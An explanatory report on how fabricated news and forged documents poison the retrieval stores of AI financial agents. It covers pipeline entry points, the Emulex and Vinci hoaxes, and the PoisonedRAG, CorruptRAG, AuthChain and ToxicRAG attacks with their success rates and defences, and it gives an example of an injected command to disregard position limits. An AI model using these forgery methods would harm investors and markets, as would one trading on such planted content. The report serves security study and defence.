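# Fabricated news in the knowledge bases of AI financial agents

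## How a financial agent reads news, and where false news can enter

A financial agent is a system, built around a large language model (LLM), that reads market data and news and produces a report, a forecast or an order to buy or sell shares. An LLM is trained on text collected up to some cut-off date, so on its own it cannot report what happened to a company last week. Developers supply recent information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a question comes in, the system searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store or knowledge base, and the model answers from the passages found there as well as from its training. Someone who places false content where the agent will retrieve it can change what the agent writes or trades, which security researchers call knowledge-base poisoning. The simplest false content is a fabricated article, a news item that reports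 an invented event and contains no instructions to the model.

### One question, from the feed to the order

Suppose a fund asks its agent every morning whether to keep its shares in a company that makes industrial pumps. Overnight, a false report that the pump maker's finance chief has resigned has appeared in the news.

The system first collects news, and designs vary widely in their sources. STEWARD, the trading system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), takes in nine RSS feeds (running lists of new items that websites publish for other programs to read), US company filings, and economic and price data. A Vietnamese system in *Enhancing Stock Market Information Retrieval with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) crawls market news from a single newspaper, VnExpress. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes deployed forecasting systems that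 draw on far more sources, using commercial search services whose indices include paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets alongside the major publishers. A forger would have to get the resignation story into VnExpress to reach the Vietnamese system, but could reach the forecasting systems through almost any outlet that the search service indexes.

Next the system splits each article into passages, often called chunks. Zhang and Stadie cut theirs at 220 words, and two weeks of news gave them between 2,867 and 4,521 passages. *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026) notes that long chunks keep more context, while short ones allow more precise matching. Splitting can also remove the record of where a text came from. A pipeline from 2023, described in *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*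 (2026), combines material from a news service, Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance in one text file, then cuts the file every 1,000 characters. Unless a passage includes the source's name, nothing in it shows which of the three it came from.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The 2023 pipeline uses 384 numbers per passage. The question gets a vector too, and a common measure of closeness between question $q$ and passage $p$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

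$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The measure reflects subject matter and does not assess whether a passage is true. A passage about the finance chief's resignation and one in which the company denies it will tend to score about equally well, since both concern the same person, company and event.

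The system stores the vectors in an index, a structure that quickly finds those nearest to the question without comparing it to every passage. Many systems add a keyword index, which matches exact names and phrases that vector search can miss. The vector index can also hold descriptive fields. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) stores the file name, year, quarter and a document summary beside each vector, so that the system can filter by them. These fields help the system find the right filing but do not establish who wrote it.

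The retriever, which ranks passages against the question, passes the top few to the model. Zhang and Stadie tested five simple forecasters that each read five passages and differed only in the retriever. A dense retriever ranks passages only by how close their vectors are to the question's. A hybrid one ranks them once by matching words and once by vectors, merges the two rankings, and has a second model score the best candidates against the question. Of the other three, one has the model write several queries, one has it alternate between searching and reasoning, and one has it grade each passage and drop those it judges incorrect. Larger systems search far more. In Zhang and Stadie's reconstruction of the AIA Forecaster, a leading forecasting system, ten agents each run up to six searches at five passages a search, for up to 300 passages in total, counting repeats. If the false resignation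 is in any one of those passages, a model will see it.

The system then builds the prompt, the complete text that the model reads: standing instructions, the question, market data and the retrieved passages. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write a trading agent as a function:

$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)$$

On day $d$ the agent receives a market snapshot $m_d$ (prices, volume, technical indicators) and a block of text $x_d$ drawn from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts' commentary. It returns an action $\alpha_d$ (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares $q_d$, a price at which to take a profit, and a price at which to sell to limit a loss. The resignation story is one item in $x_d$. The builder wants the agent to treat news as evidence and act on it, so selling the pump maker's shares because of this story breaks none of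 the agent's rules.

The harm a false item does depends on how the agent acts on it. If the agent writes a report, a person may still call to check the story. *AllPath* (2026) describes a personal trading agent whose operator chooses one of three settings for each rule in a strategy: "notify" tells the human, "confirm" queues an order for approval, and "auto" executes the order within risk caps. The invented resignation wastes a few minutes under "notify", but under "auto" the agent can trade on it before anyone has read it.

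### Entry points, by the access they need

A forger can get the resignation into this chain at several places. The list runs roughly from the least access to the most.

1. Publishing on the open web or through a paid press-release service. The forger needs a website or the price of a release, and no contact with the agent at all. The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's experiments knows only the forecasting question, cannot see the model, the retriever or its queries, and gets no feedback. The one thing this attacker does is publish before the forecast date and leave the collecting to the archive.

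2. Posting on a channel that the feed collects, such as X, Reddit or an investor forum. An ordinary account is enough. A stolen account is better, because it lends the post a trusted name: on 23 April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Wang and Saxena, who recount the case in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, leave such takeovers out of their own tests and give their attacker nothing beyond the ability to post.

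3. Uploading to an internal store. Funds and banks can keep closed collections of filings, broker research and their own notes. Here the forger needs permission to write, which in practice means an employee, a supplier or someone with a stolen login. The planted document must still rank high enough for the retriever to pick it, and then lead the model to the false answer.

4. Altering a data tool's output. Agents fetch prices, calendars and headlines by calling tools, programs that return data on request, and whoever controls the tool or breaks into the service behind it controls what comes back. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, count delaying and selectively manipulating a feed among these attacks, along with outright forgery. Delay is an awkward one for a defender, because every item can be genuine. The agent just receives the pump maker's denial an hour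 late.

5. Writing to the agent's memory, or to an earlier report that the agent reuses as a source. *F²Agent* (2026) summarises the articles it selects for a stock and a date, saves the summary, and on a repeated query returns the saved summary without fetching the articles again. STEWARD carries a running narrative of market themes from one session to the next. Direct tampering with such records takes access to the operator's own machines. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena warn that it is also slow to come to light, since the losses it causes look like ordinary market noise.

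The easy entry points are more dangerous than their place in the list suggests, because a false item that enters through one of them can reach the harder ones without further work by the forger. If the resignation arrives as a press release and the agent summarises it into its memory, the agent has put the false claim where a forger would otherwise need inside access to write it. The summary remains in memory even after the press-release service withdraws the item the next morning.

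Published designs do little to stop any of this. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found none whose paper describes both checking where a news item came from and comparing it with other sources before the agent acts. Their ratings are based on the papers, and commercial products may well have controls that no paper mentions. But they point out that builders copy a few published designs, so some deployed agents probably have the same gap.

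### False evidence and false instructions

Writers on AI security often file the fabricated article under better-known problems, and the finance chief helps to keep them apart.

In knowledge-base poisoning, the agent retrieves a false news item, such as a report that an executive has resigned. The item makes a claim but contains no instructions. Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles on stocks also contain no price figures or forecasts, so the model has to infer that the news is bad.

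Prompt injection is text that tries to give the model new instructions, such as telling the agent to disregard its position limits and sell. A filter can look for such commands because they don't belong in a news story. Wang and Saxena point out in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that filters against injection miss plausible false news because it contains no instruction. An injected command also competes with the agent's standing orders, but those orders tell the agent to use news such as a false report that the finance chief has resigned. In the tests in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false information changed trading decisions far more often than injected commands did.

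In training-data poisoning, the forger plants the fake resignation in text that a developer later uses to train a model. The model may then repeat it even with the retrieval store switched off. The forger needs a way into the training data and has to wait a long time for the attack to work, so this method can't put a resignation dated last night into a model whose training ended months ago.

When a resignation is hallucinated, the model invents the event, and no retrieved passage reports it. An editor can catch this error by looking up the passages behind the sentence. That check alone will not catch a resignation that comes from a poisoned store, because the agent can cite a forged passage there that does support the sentence.

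Wang and Saxena also distinguish poisoning a curated store, which requires write access to it, from what they call information injection, which requires only a public post. The distinction matters for deciding whom to keep out, but it blurs when a store automatically adds posts from an open feed, because someone without write access can then get a document into the store. Knowledge-base poisoning, in the broad sense, covers both.

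### Brokers that let customers connect agents

Until recently, mostly firms and hobbyist programmers used agents that could place real orders. In 2026, at least three US retail brokers let customers connect their own agents to their accounts. All three use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications call outside services.

Robinhood (2026) announced its service on 27 May. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in an account set aside for it, and it can trade there without confirmation if the customer has allowed this. Robinhood has since added agents that customers set up inside its app; Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approval of each trade as the default, and disclaims any supervision or auditing of the outside agents. The Information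 reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers, and Wang and Saxena give a company figure of more than 150,000 by September. These figures count opened accounts, so they do not show how much money the agents manage or how many trade unattended.

Interactive Brokers is stricter. Under its standard arrangement, the agent prepares instructions and the customer submits every order. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* also describes an option called Autonomous Trading, in which the agent can trade without approval for each order. It trades in a separate partition with its own cash and cannot use margin loans or sell short. To qualify, a customer must first approve at least ten of the agent's trades, of $100 or more each, over two weeks. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, on the company's Irish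 site, describes the service as planned for eligible clients and closed to new sign-ups in the UK.

*Using the Public Hosted MCP Server*, a guide from the broker Public, warns that an agent's trade is a real order with real money and tells customers to review the details before confirming. It doesn't describe any step where Public itself holds an order until the customer approves it, so the AI application may be responsible for that check.

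How much the false story of a resignation at the pump maker could affect these accounts depends on what the customer has asked the agent to do. Several of Interactive Brokers' sample tasks for autonomous trading rely on prices, such as closing any position that falls 15% below its cost. An agent with that task reads no news, so a fabricated article can affect it only by moving the share price. One of Robinhood's sample requests has the agent go through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies. That agent relies on the news directly, and a false article about a little-known company has little genuine coverage to compete with.

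## Emulex and Vinci: false executive departures that moved share prices

Forgers were announcing false executive departures long before AI financial agents existed, and official records of two such hoaxes document each step from the forger to the share price. In August 2000, Emulex, a technology company in Costa Mesa, California, lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. In November 2016, the share price of Vinci, a French construction group, fell 18% in eight minutes. Both forgers paired the departure with a restatement of the accounts, so that each claim seemed to explain the other, and both fooled professionals who could have checked the claims by telephone.

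### Emulex, 25 August 2000

Mark Jakob was a 23-year-old student who had until recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases. On 17 and 18 August he sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at an average of $80. A short seller sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, so he gains if the price falls. Emulex rose to more than $113 by 24 August, which left Jakob over $97,000 down. Most of the trading figures come from a complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000) filed six days after the hoax.

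That evening Jakob emailed Internet Wire from a college computer, under an alias, and asked it to issue a release on Emulex's behalf. ClickZ's *The Real Inside Traitor*, a trade-press account based on FBI reports, adds that the release looked like the work of a public-relations firm and came with an order to hold it until the market opened. Internet Wire sent it out at 9:30 the next morning in New York, which was 6:30 at Emulex's offices in California. Jakob claimed in the release that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned, and that Emulex would revise its earnings from a profit to a loss.

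At 10:13, 43 minutes after the release became public, a news service ran a headline based on it. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares were traded and the price fell by almost $61. The Los Angeles Times' *Man Accused in Emulex Hoax Is Released on Bail* reports a total fall of 62%. If the newspaper measured from the previous day's $113, the shares lost about $70, and all but about $9 of that came after the headline. Traders seem to have largely ignored the release on Internet Wire and reacted to the news service's headline, which only repeated it.

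Emulex told Nasdaq, where its shares were listed, that the release was false, and Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29. Trading resumed the same day and the shares closed at $105.75, about 6% lower than the day before. People who had sold in between lost about $50 million, according to the authorities' estimate reported by the Los Angeles Times. Jakob had bought back his borrowed shares just before the halt, for a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 more, and he made another $186,000 by selling them three days later.

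News On 6 reported that investigators traced the release within a few hours, and that Jakob called a former colleague at Internet Wire that same afternoon to ask about the affair as if he were not involved. According to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001), he pleaded guilty that December to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that he was sentenced to 44 months in prison.

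### Vinci, 22 November 2016

Whoever forged the Vinci release emailed it directly to newsrooms instead of using a press-release service. *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), from the French markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), records the sequence almost to the second. At 16:05, while the Paris exchange was open, Bloomberg News and other agencies received a 590-word release in French under Vinci's name. According to the release, Vinci had found accounting irregularities, dismissed its finance chief, and decided to revise its accounts for 2015 and the first half of 2016, turning profits into losses.

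The email went to Bloomberg's Speed Desk, whose journalists turn company announcements into one-line headlines for traders' terminals. The first headline appeared at 16:06:04. By 16:07 two journalists had sent ten headlines, which reported the dismissal twice and the 2015 loss twice. Other agencies, including Dow Jones and Deutsche Presse-Agentur, also carried the story. Vinci's shares fell 18.28% within eight minutes of Bloomberg's headlines.

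At 16:08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci told the two journalists on the desk that someone had sent Bloomberg a fake Vinci release in 2014, then checked the new release and noticed that its web domain was not the company's. After this warning, the head of the Paris bureau halted the headlines and the newsroom began telephoning. The journalists rang the number printed in the release, and the person who answered confirmed the release. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021), the appeal judgment in the case, records that they doubted this person's identity and then reached Vinci's real head of communications, whom the bureau chief knew personally. The head of communications denied the whole story at 16:10.

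Bloomberg issued its first correction four minutes later, and by 16:16:32 it had deleted the headlines and published five corrections. The shares recovered most of their loss and closed down 3.78%. The AMF calculated that investors who sold on the false news lost €6.5 million.

At 16:27 a second forged email arrived in Vinci's name. The sender denounced the first release as disinformation and correctly denied that the finance chief had been dismissed. A reader who judged the email only by whether its claims were correct would have accepted it as coming from Vinci. Vinci posted its genuine denial on its website at 17:02.

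Vinci filed a criminal complaint. The police found that the web domain was registered under an invented identity and the telephone line under a stolen one. They never identified the forger, and prosecutors closed the inquiry.

### The fine against Bloomberg

That left Bloomberg as the only party punished. In December 2019 the AMF's enforcement committee fined it €5 million under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12 forbids spreading false information likely to push a share price to an artificial level, if the person spreading it knew or ought to have known that it was false. Nobody claimed that Bloomberg knew, so the case depended on whether it ought to have known.

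Article 21 requires regulators to judge journalists' conduct by the rules on press freedom and the codes of their profession, unless they profited from the false news or meant to mislead the market. Bloomberg argued that this exempted honest journalists from the regulation. It also pointed out that France has no binding code for journalists, and that the forger's elaborate deception had fooled other large agencies too. It argued that a news desk passing on announcements from an apparently credible source need not make the same checks as an investigative reporter, and that heavy fines would make financial journalists censor themselves, leaving markets less well informed.

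Press organisations supported Bloomberg. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press stressed in a letter that Bloomberg had been the first outlet to expose the fake and the only one the AMF pursued (RCFP, 2021). A Bloomberg spokesman told Reuters that the AMF had failed to find the hoaxer and had chosen to penalise a media outlet instead.

The Paris appeal court rejected the main argument, holding that Article 21 sets out how a regulator should judge a journalist but exempts nobody. The judges then turned to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which the media must normally verify factual claims before publishing them, and need firmer grounds for more serious claims. Whether a journalist can be excused from verifying a claim depends largely on how damaging it is and how credible the source could reasonably seem. Here the allegation was serious, and the source was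 a single email that had not been sent through a secure channel. The judges thought that even a quick reading should have raised doubts. The French text, supposedly from a French company, contained English legal terms. In it, the chief executive supposedly called his management "very shocked" and denied rumours of insolvency, although the company was in good financial health.

According to the judgment, the need to publish quickly affects how much checking a financial journalist can be expected to do, but it does not remove the duty to check. The two journalists had 64 seconds. They admitted that they had looked at the date, place and general appearance of the release, but had read only parts of it and had not seen the sender's address.

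The court reduced the fine to €3 million because the AMF had given no credit for the quick corrections, which had helped the share price recover. Bloomberg had blamed the two journalists for breaking its internal procedures, but the court held the company responsible because the headlines had run on its terminals. The AMF had already doubted how seriously Bloomberg took the breach, since the company had paid each journalist two-thirds of their expected bonus and given one a 2.4% pay rise.

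Bloomberg appealed again, to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for commercial cases, and five press organisations intervened in its support. The court dismissed the appeal in *Arrêt n° 85 FS-B+R* (2024). The court's English translation, *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), sets out the rule. A journalist who publishes false news without profiting from it or meaning to mislead can be sanctioned for market manipulation only if he ignored the rules of his profession. A news agency that checks a story properly and is still fooled therefore has a defence.

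The weakest part of the appeal court's reasoning is its reliance on style. The judges acknowledged that two of the phrases they found sensational closely resemble wording in a genuine 2002 release in which the American company WorldCom disclosed its own accounting irregularities. A forger with a language model could also avoid the anglicisms. The wrong web domain and the denial from Vinci are much better evidence, because they do not depend on how well the forger writes.

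Neither court considered automated publishing. The rule they applied covers whoever spreads false information, so it is more relevant to a firm whose agent publishes market reports than to a fund whose agent only trades.

### AI-written stories about a soda-ash producer

On 3 August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator disclosed a penalty against an individual investor, born in 1997, who had used AI tools to write false stories. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the findings.

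The investor ran an account on Baidu's publishing platform. On 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles claiming that a boiler failure had stopped production at a soda-ash company in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later he posted thirteen more about earthquake damage to the company's factory. By the day after publication, the first batch had 2,061 reads and the second had 6,733. He traded soda-ash futures over the same period and made 85,000 yuan after fees. The regulator confiscated that sum and fined him 400,000 yuan.

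He argued that the offence was minor, that he was not at fault, that the stories had not affected the market and that his profit did not come from them. The regulator answered that he had made up and published the stories without checking anything, and that any gain from futures trading during the offence counts as illegal income. It did not have to show that the stories moved the price, and 金融界 reports no price movement. The case is therefore weaker evidence of market impact than Emulex or Vinci, where the share price falls can be timed against the headlines.

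Fewer than 9,000 reads is a small human audience, but an AI agent could still find the articles through a search index. If the index collected all seventeen, thirteen of them would make the same claim about an earthquake. An agent that reads five passages at a time could draw all five from those thirteen.

金融界 also describes a penalty that the Beijing office imposed in May 2026. One man had published a false story about large additional chip orders at a listed company, and a second person had rewritten it with more exaggeration, so anyone who found both articles would have seen two sources for the same false story. The second person asked for leniency partly because AI had generated the text, and the regulator refused. The pair had made less than 300 yuan in total, and their fines totaled 450,000 yuan.

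### Checks the readers could have made

The simplest way to check the Emulex story was to call Emulex. Internet Wire had time to do so because Jakob's email arrived the evening before publication, but the SEC describes no contact with the company until after the price had collapsed. The news service that ran the 10:13 headline could also have called. In the Vinci case, the bureau chief settled the matter by using existing contacts to speak to the right person, whereas the phone number in the release led to someone who vouched for the release. An agent usually has no one to call, so its builder has to make it hold the order until a person has called the company.

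The false release was not on Vinci's own website, and both French courts noted that a direct visit would have exposed it. One of the journalists did try the link in the release after the headlines had gone out. Bloomberg's security filter blocked it at first, and when he got through, he found a copy of Vinci's site where the forger had posted the release in French and English. An agent with a browsing tool could make the same mistake by following the link and counting the copy as confirmation. To avoid this, someone has to give the agent a list of official company web addresses in advance and have it ignore the ones supplied in the story.

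Bloomberg had also built a check on senders. Its software, called NQUE, marked email from approved addresses in green and from unknown ones in red. One of the two journalists did not use it, and the other used it for different functions. The AMF found that it would have been little help to them, because only eight of the forty companies in the CAC 40, France's main share index, had registered addresses. Genuine email from the other thirty-two, including Vinci, would also have been marked red, a false-positive rate of effectively 100%. Journalists could dismiss the warning with one click. A sender check for an agent will also flag genuine items if its list of approved sources is incomplete, and it will fail if the system drops the sender's details when it splits an article into passages.

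A language model can read all 590 words in 64 seconds, which the journalists could not do. Reading to the end helps only if the forger has left mistakes in the text and the model has been told to look for them. Memory of earlier hoaxes helped more in Paris. Bloomberg's collection of fake releases, called the Hoax Board, included the 2014 attempt on Vinci, but it was the former Vinci correspondent who made the connection. An agent lacks that kind of memory unless its builder gives it a record of past forgeries and makes it search that record whenever a story would trigger a trade.

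Some investors in the soda-ash case asked the company questions through the Shenzhen stock exchange's public question-and-answer platform. An agent could monitor the platform for answers, but it would have to wait for the company to reply.

Traders in Emulex and Vinci could also have waited. A shareholder who did nothing all day ended about 6% down in Emulex and 3.78% down in Vinci, while the unluckiest sellers took most of a 62% or 18% fall. If the news had been true, waiting would have lost more money than selling at once, which is why traders pay for fast headlines. An agent's builder could limit the losses from waiting by delaying only orders that rest on a single unconfirmed report of a departure or a restatement. Even a ten-minute delay would have been enough to see Bloomberg's first corrections. The agent must then match the correction to any copy of the story it has already saved.

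## PoisonedRAG: forged documents in a closed document store

The Emulex and Vinci forgers had to get their releases past journalists, but a forger who can put a document into an agent's retrieval store only has to get it past a ranking formula and a language model. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), sets out what that takes, and later attacks still build on its definitions. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, published the paper in 2025. The attack itself is now mostly outdated. Its default target was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and newer attacks need only one forged document where PoisonedRAG used five.

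The document stores in these experiments are closed, meaning that the researchers add the forgeries themselves to a fixed collection of texts. Their results therefore show what happens once a forged document is in the store, but not how hard it is to get one in.

### What a forged text has to do

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question, such as who runs a certain company, and a false answer to it. The attacker cannot read the store or query the model. In what Zou and colleagues call the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a firm uses a retriever that anyone can download. In both settings, the attacker can only add $N$ texts per question to the store.

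Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the genuine store and $\Gamma$ the set of forged texts. The attacker has $M$ target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$, each with a false answer $R_i$. For any question, $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the set of $k$ passages that the retriever picks from the genuine and forged texts together. The attacker wants the $\Gamma$ that solves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

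The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 when it doesn't. The sum counts the questions on which the attack worked, and dividing it by $M$ gives their share, the attack success rate (ASR). The attacker cannot choose what the model reads, because the retriever selects documents by similarity.

Nobody outside the system could solve this directly, since it would take a view of the whole store and of the model. Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that each forged text $P$ should meet for its question $Q$ and false answer $R$:

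$$P\in\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q;\{P\})=R$$

The retrieval condition, on the left, requires the text to rank among the top $k$ passages. The generation condition, on the right, requires a model to give the false answer when it reads only this text. In a real run, the model usually reads the forgery alongside other passages, some of which may contradict it, so a text can meet both conditions and still fail. Most of the later work tries to address this problem.

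The two conditions can conflict. A text that matches the question as closely as possible may contain no answer, while one that argues for the false answer may rank too low to be retrieved. Using the Natural Questions dataset, Zou and colleagues tested attacks that met only one condition. When they optimized texts only for retrieval, those texts made up nearly everything the model retrieved, but it gave the false answer at most 3% of the time. When they optimized texts only to steer the model's output, none were retrieved, and the model gave the false answer 2% of the time.

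### A worked example of displacement

Suppose an agent looks up the pump maker's revenue for last year and reads the five best-matching passages. The table gives invented similarity scores for the genuine passages and for up to five forgeries, A to E.

| Rank | No forgery | One forgery | Three forgeries | Five forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annual report, 0.84 | A, 0.91 | A, 0.91 | A, 0.91 |
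| 2 | Results release, 0.81 | Annual report, 0.84 | B, 0.89 | B, 0.89 |
| 3 | Broker's note, 0.77 | Results release, 0.81 | C, 0.88 | C, 0.88 |
| 4 | Quarterly breakdown, 0.72 | Broker's note, 0.77 | Annual report, 0.84 | D, 0.86 |
| 5 | Previous year's report, 0.69 | Quarterly breakdown, 0.72 | Results release, 0.81 | E, 0.85 |

With five forgeries in the store, the annual report is still there, unaltered, but it now ranks sixth. The agent retrieves only the top five documents, so the model reads only forgeries.

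The agent will read a single forgery if it scores above 0.69, the score of the fifth-best genuine passage. Adding a million documents about other companies would not change that threshold, so a store's size alone protects it very little. More genuine documents about this company's revenue would raise the threshold. Reading ten passages instead of five would also help, because the agent would then see all five genuine passages as well as the forgeries.

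### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections, two from Wikipedia (2.7 million and 5.2 million texts) and one from web pages (8.8 million texts). For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages to answer each one. Without the planted texts, it answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly.

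PoisonedRAG reports a headline success rate of 90%. In the black-box setting with PaLM 2, the rates were 97%, 99% and 91% on the three collections, and across eight models they ranged from 88% to 99%. In a separate test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, they ranged from 94% to 100%. A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, and the researchers found similar rates when they read the replies themselves.

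These numbers are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because in most runs the model had little or no genuine text to weigh against the false claim, as with the agent in the last column of the table. The system read five passages, there were five forgeries, and between 89% and 100% of the passages it read were forged. The success rate fell when Zou and colleagues let the system read more than five passages, because the extra ones were genuine, and when they put fewer forgeries among the five.

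One comparison in PoisonedRAG is closer to fabricated news. It used texts that stated the false claim with no tuning for the search, and they succeeded on 69%, 100% and 57% of the questions. The texts were still short passages that each answered one known question, so they were neater than a typical news article. But a forger who writes plainly about the right subject evidently gets much of the effect without knowing anything about retrievers.

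The attack succeeded less often against an agent that Zou and colleagues built to alternate between reasoning and searching until it has an answer. Success rates dropped to 72%, 58% and 52%. They don't isolate the cause, but a likely one is that the agent writes its own search queries, which match the forged texts less closely than the original question would. This is consistent with their rewording test, in which success fell from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79% when another model rephrased each question before the search. A forger therefore has to guess the search queries, which is fairly easy with financial agents because most of them will eventually search for a company's revenue or the name of its finance chief.

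Self-RAG and CRAG, two retrieval designs that check passages before using them, did not stop the attack either. Black-box attacks succeeded against them between 73% and 87% of the time. Both designs largely judge whether a passage is relevant to the question, so a forged passage that answers the question can pass the check.

### Attacks that need one document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that PoisonedRAG is unrealistic because it works only when the forgeries outnumber the passages that support the correct answer. To see how many forgeries that takes, they ran 50 ordinary questions through a system with no forgeries in it and had a model judge whether the top five passages for each were relevant to the answer. For most questions, fewer than three were. Five forgeries were more than enough to outnumber them,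 but planting five takes more work and is easier to notice than planting one.

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, adds a single text per question. Because one text can't outnumber those supporting the correct answer, it presents that answer as out of date and the false one as current. Zhang and colleagues reason that models tend to favor recent information. In one version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it looks less like a template. Chang, Li and colleagues also use only one document in *One Shot Dominance*. Their attack, AuthChain, supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

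*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines these ideas. Its forged document says that the old answer used to be right, invents events that changed it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. This gives a model a reason to discard the right answer, whether the model learned that answer in training or retrieved it in another passage. Jakob and the Vinci forger did something similar by hand when they paired an executive's departure with a restatement of the accounts.

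Lu and colleagues reran the earlier attacks with one document each, on 100 questions per collection and four small models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four models.

| Attack, one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
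| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG does far worse with one forged text than it did with five, which supports the criticism that it relied on planting several texts. But the models and document stores also changed between the two papers, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the number of texts.

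In the MS-MARCO column, at least one PoisonedRAG forgery reached the top five for 88% of the questions, against 66% for ToxicRAG. But PoisonedRAG changed the answer on only 34% to 43% of the questions, while ToxicRAG changed it on 61% to 63%, nearly all of those where a forgery was retrieved. The comparison is rough because the retrieval counts include forgeries written for other questions. Still, it suggests that a defender who checks only for texts that rank suspiciously high would be looking for the weaker attack.

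The other two columns deserve much less weight. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 forged ones, so nearly half the store was false. HotpotQA had 200 genuine passages, and only MS-MARCO, with 9,139, resembled a working collection. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. The model that wrote the forged texts also judged whether they had worked. All four target models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, claim no statistical significance, and tested no defences.

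Rates from different papers are even harder to compare, since each paper uses its own document store, questions and test of success. A 2025 benchmark tried to fix this by running thirteen poisoning attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. ToxicRAG came later, so no common test covers it yet.

### A false revenue figure

In March 2026 a developer who posts as aminerj turned the idea into a financial example that could run on a home computer. He built a store of five company documents, one of which gave revenue as $24.7 million, and then added three forged ones. The system then reported revenue of $8.3 million. AI Minor News Flash's *Polluting RAG Knowledge Sources!* (2026), a short news summary, says that the whole system ran on a MacBook Pro. The model was a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

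In *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, aminerj explained on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the retriever had given the model three sources at once, and the correct figure was among them. The model reported the false figure of $8.3 million because the forged documents described the correct one, $24.7 million, as a known error. They also claimed approval from senior people at the company, while the genuine document was a plain financial summary with no indication of who had approved it. This is CorruptRAG's method applied to accounts, where it works well because companies do restate their revenue. If this company really had done so, the model's answer would have been right.

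One reader objected on roughly those grounds, writing that someone had added three clearly worded documents to a library of five to change a single answer, and that the system was working as intended. Another pointed out that a person who knew nothing about the documents' history could make the same mistake. aminerj conceded that the trick is old. But he thought a person reading all eight documents would probably notice the conflict and ask somebody, whereas the model just writes an answer, possibly hundreds of times a day.

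The readers' objection to the tiny library is fair. aminerj himself called it the best case for an attacker, and said that a mature collection would take proportionally more forged documents. PoisonedRAG's results suggest that he overstated this. Five texts were enough among millions, because the number needed depends on how many genuine passages answer the same question. Hundreds of passages might give the revenue of a large listed company, in filings, news and broker research, while only one might give that of a small private company.

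He reported a 95% success rate with no defence, then measured five defences:

- Cleaning documents as they enter the store had no effect, according to daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a summary of his article. That is unsurprising if the cleaning looks for suspicious commands, since a false revenue figure contains none.
- Prompt hardening, which means telling the model to be wary of retrieved text, brought the rate down to 85%.
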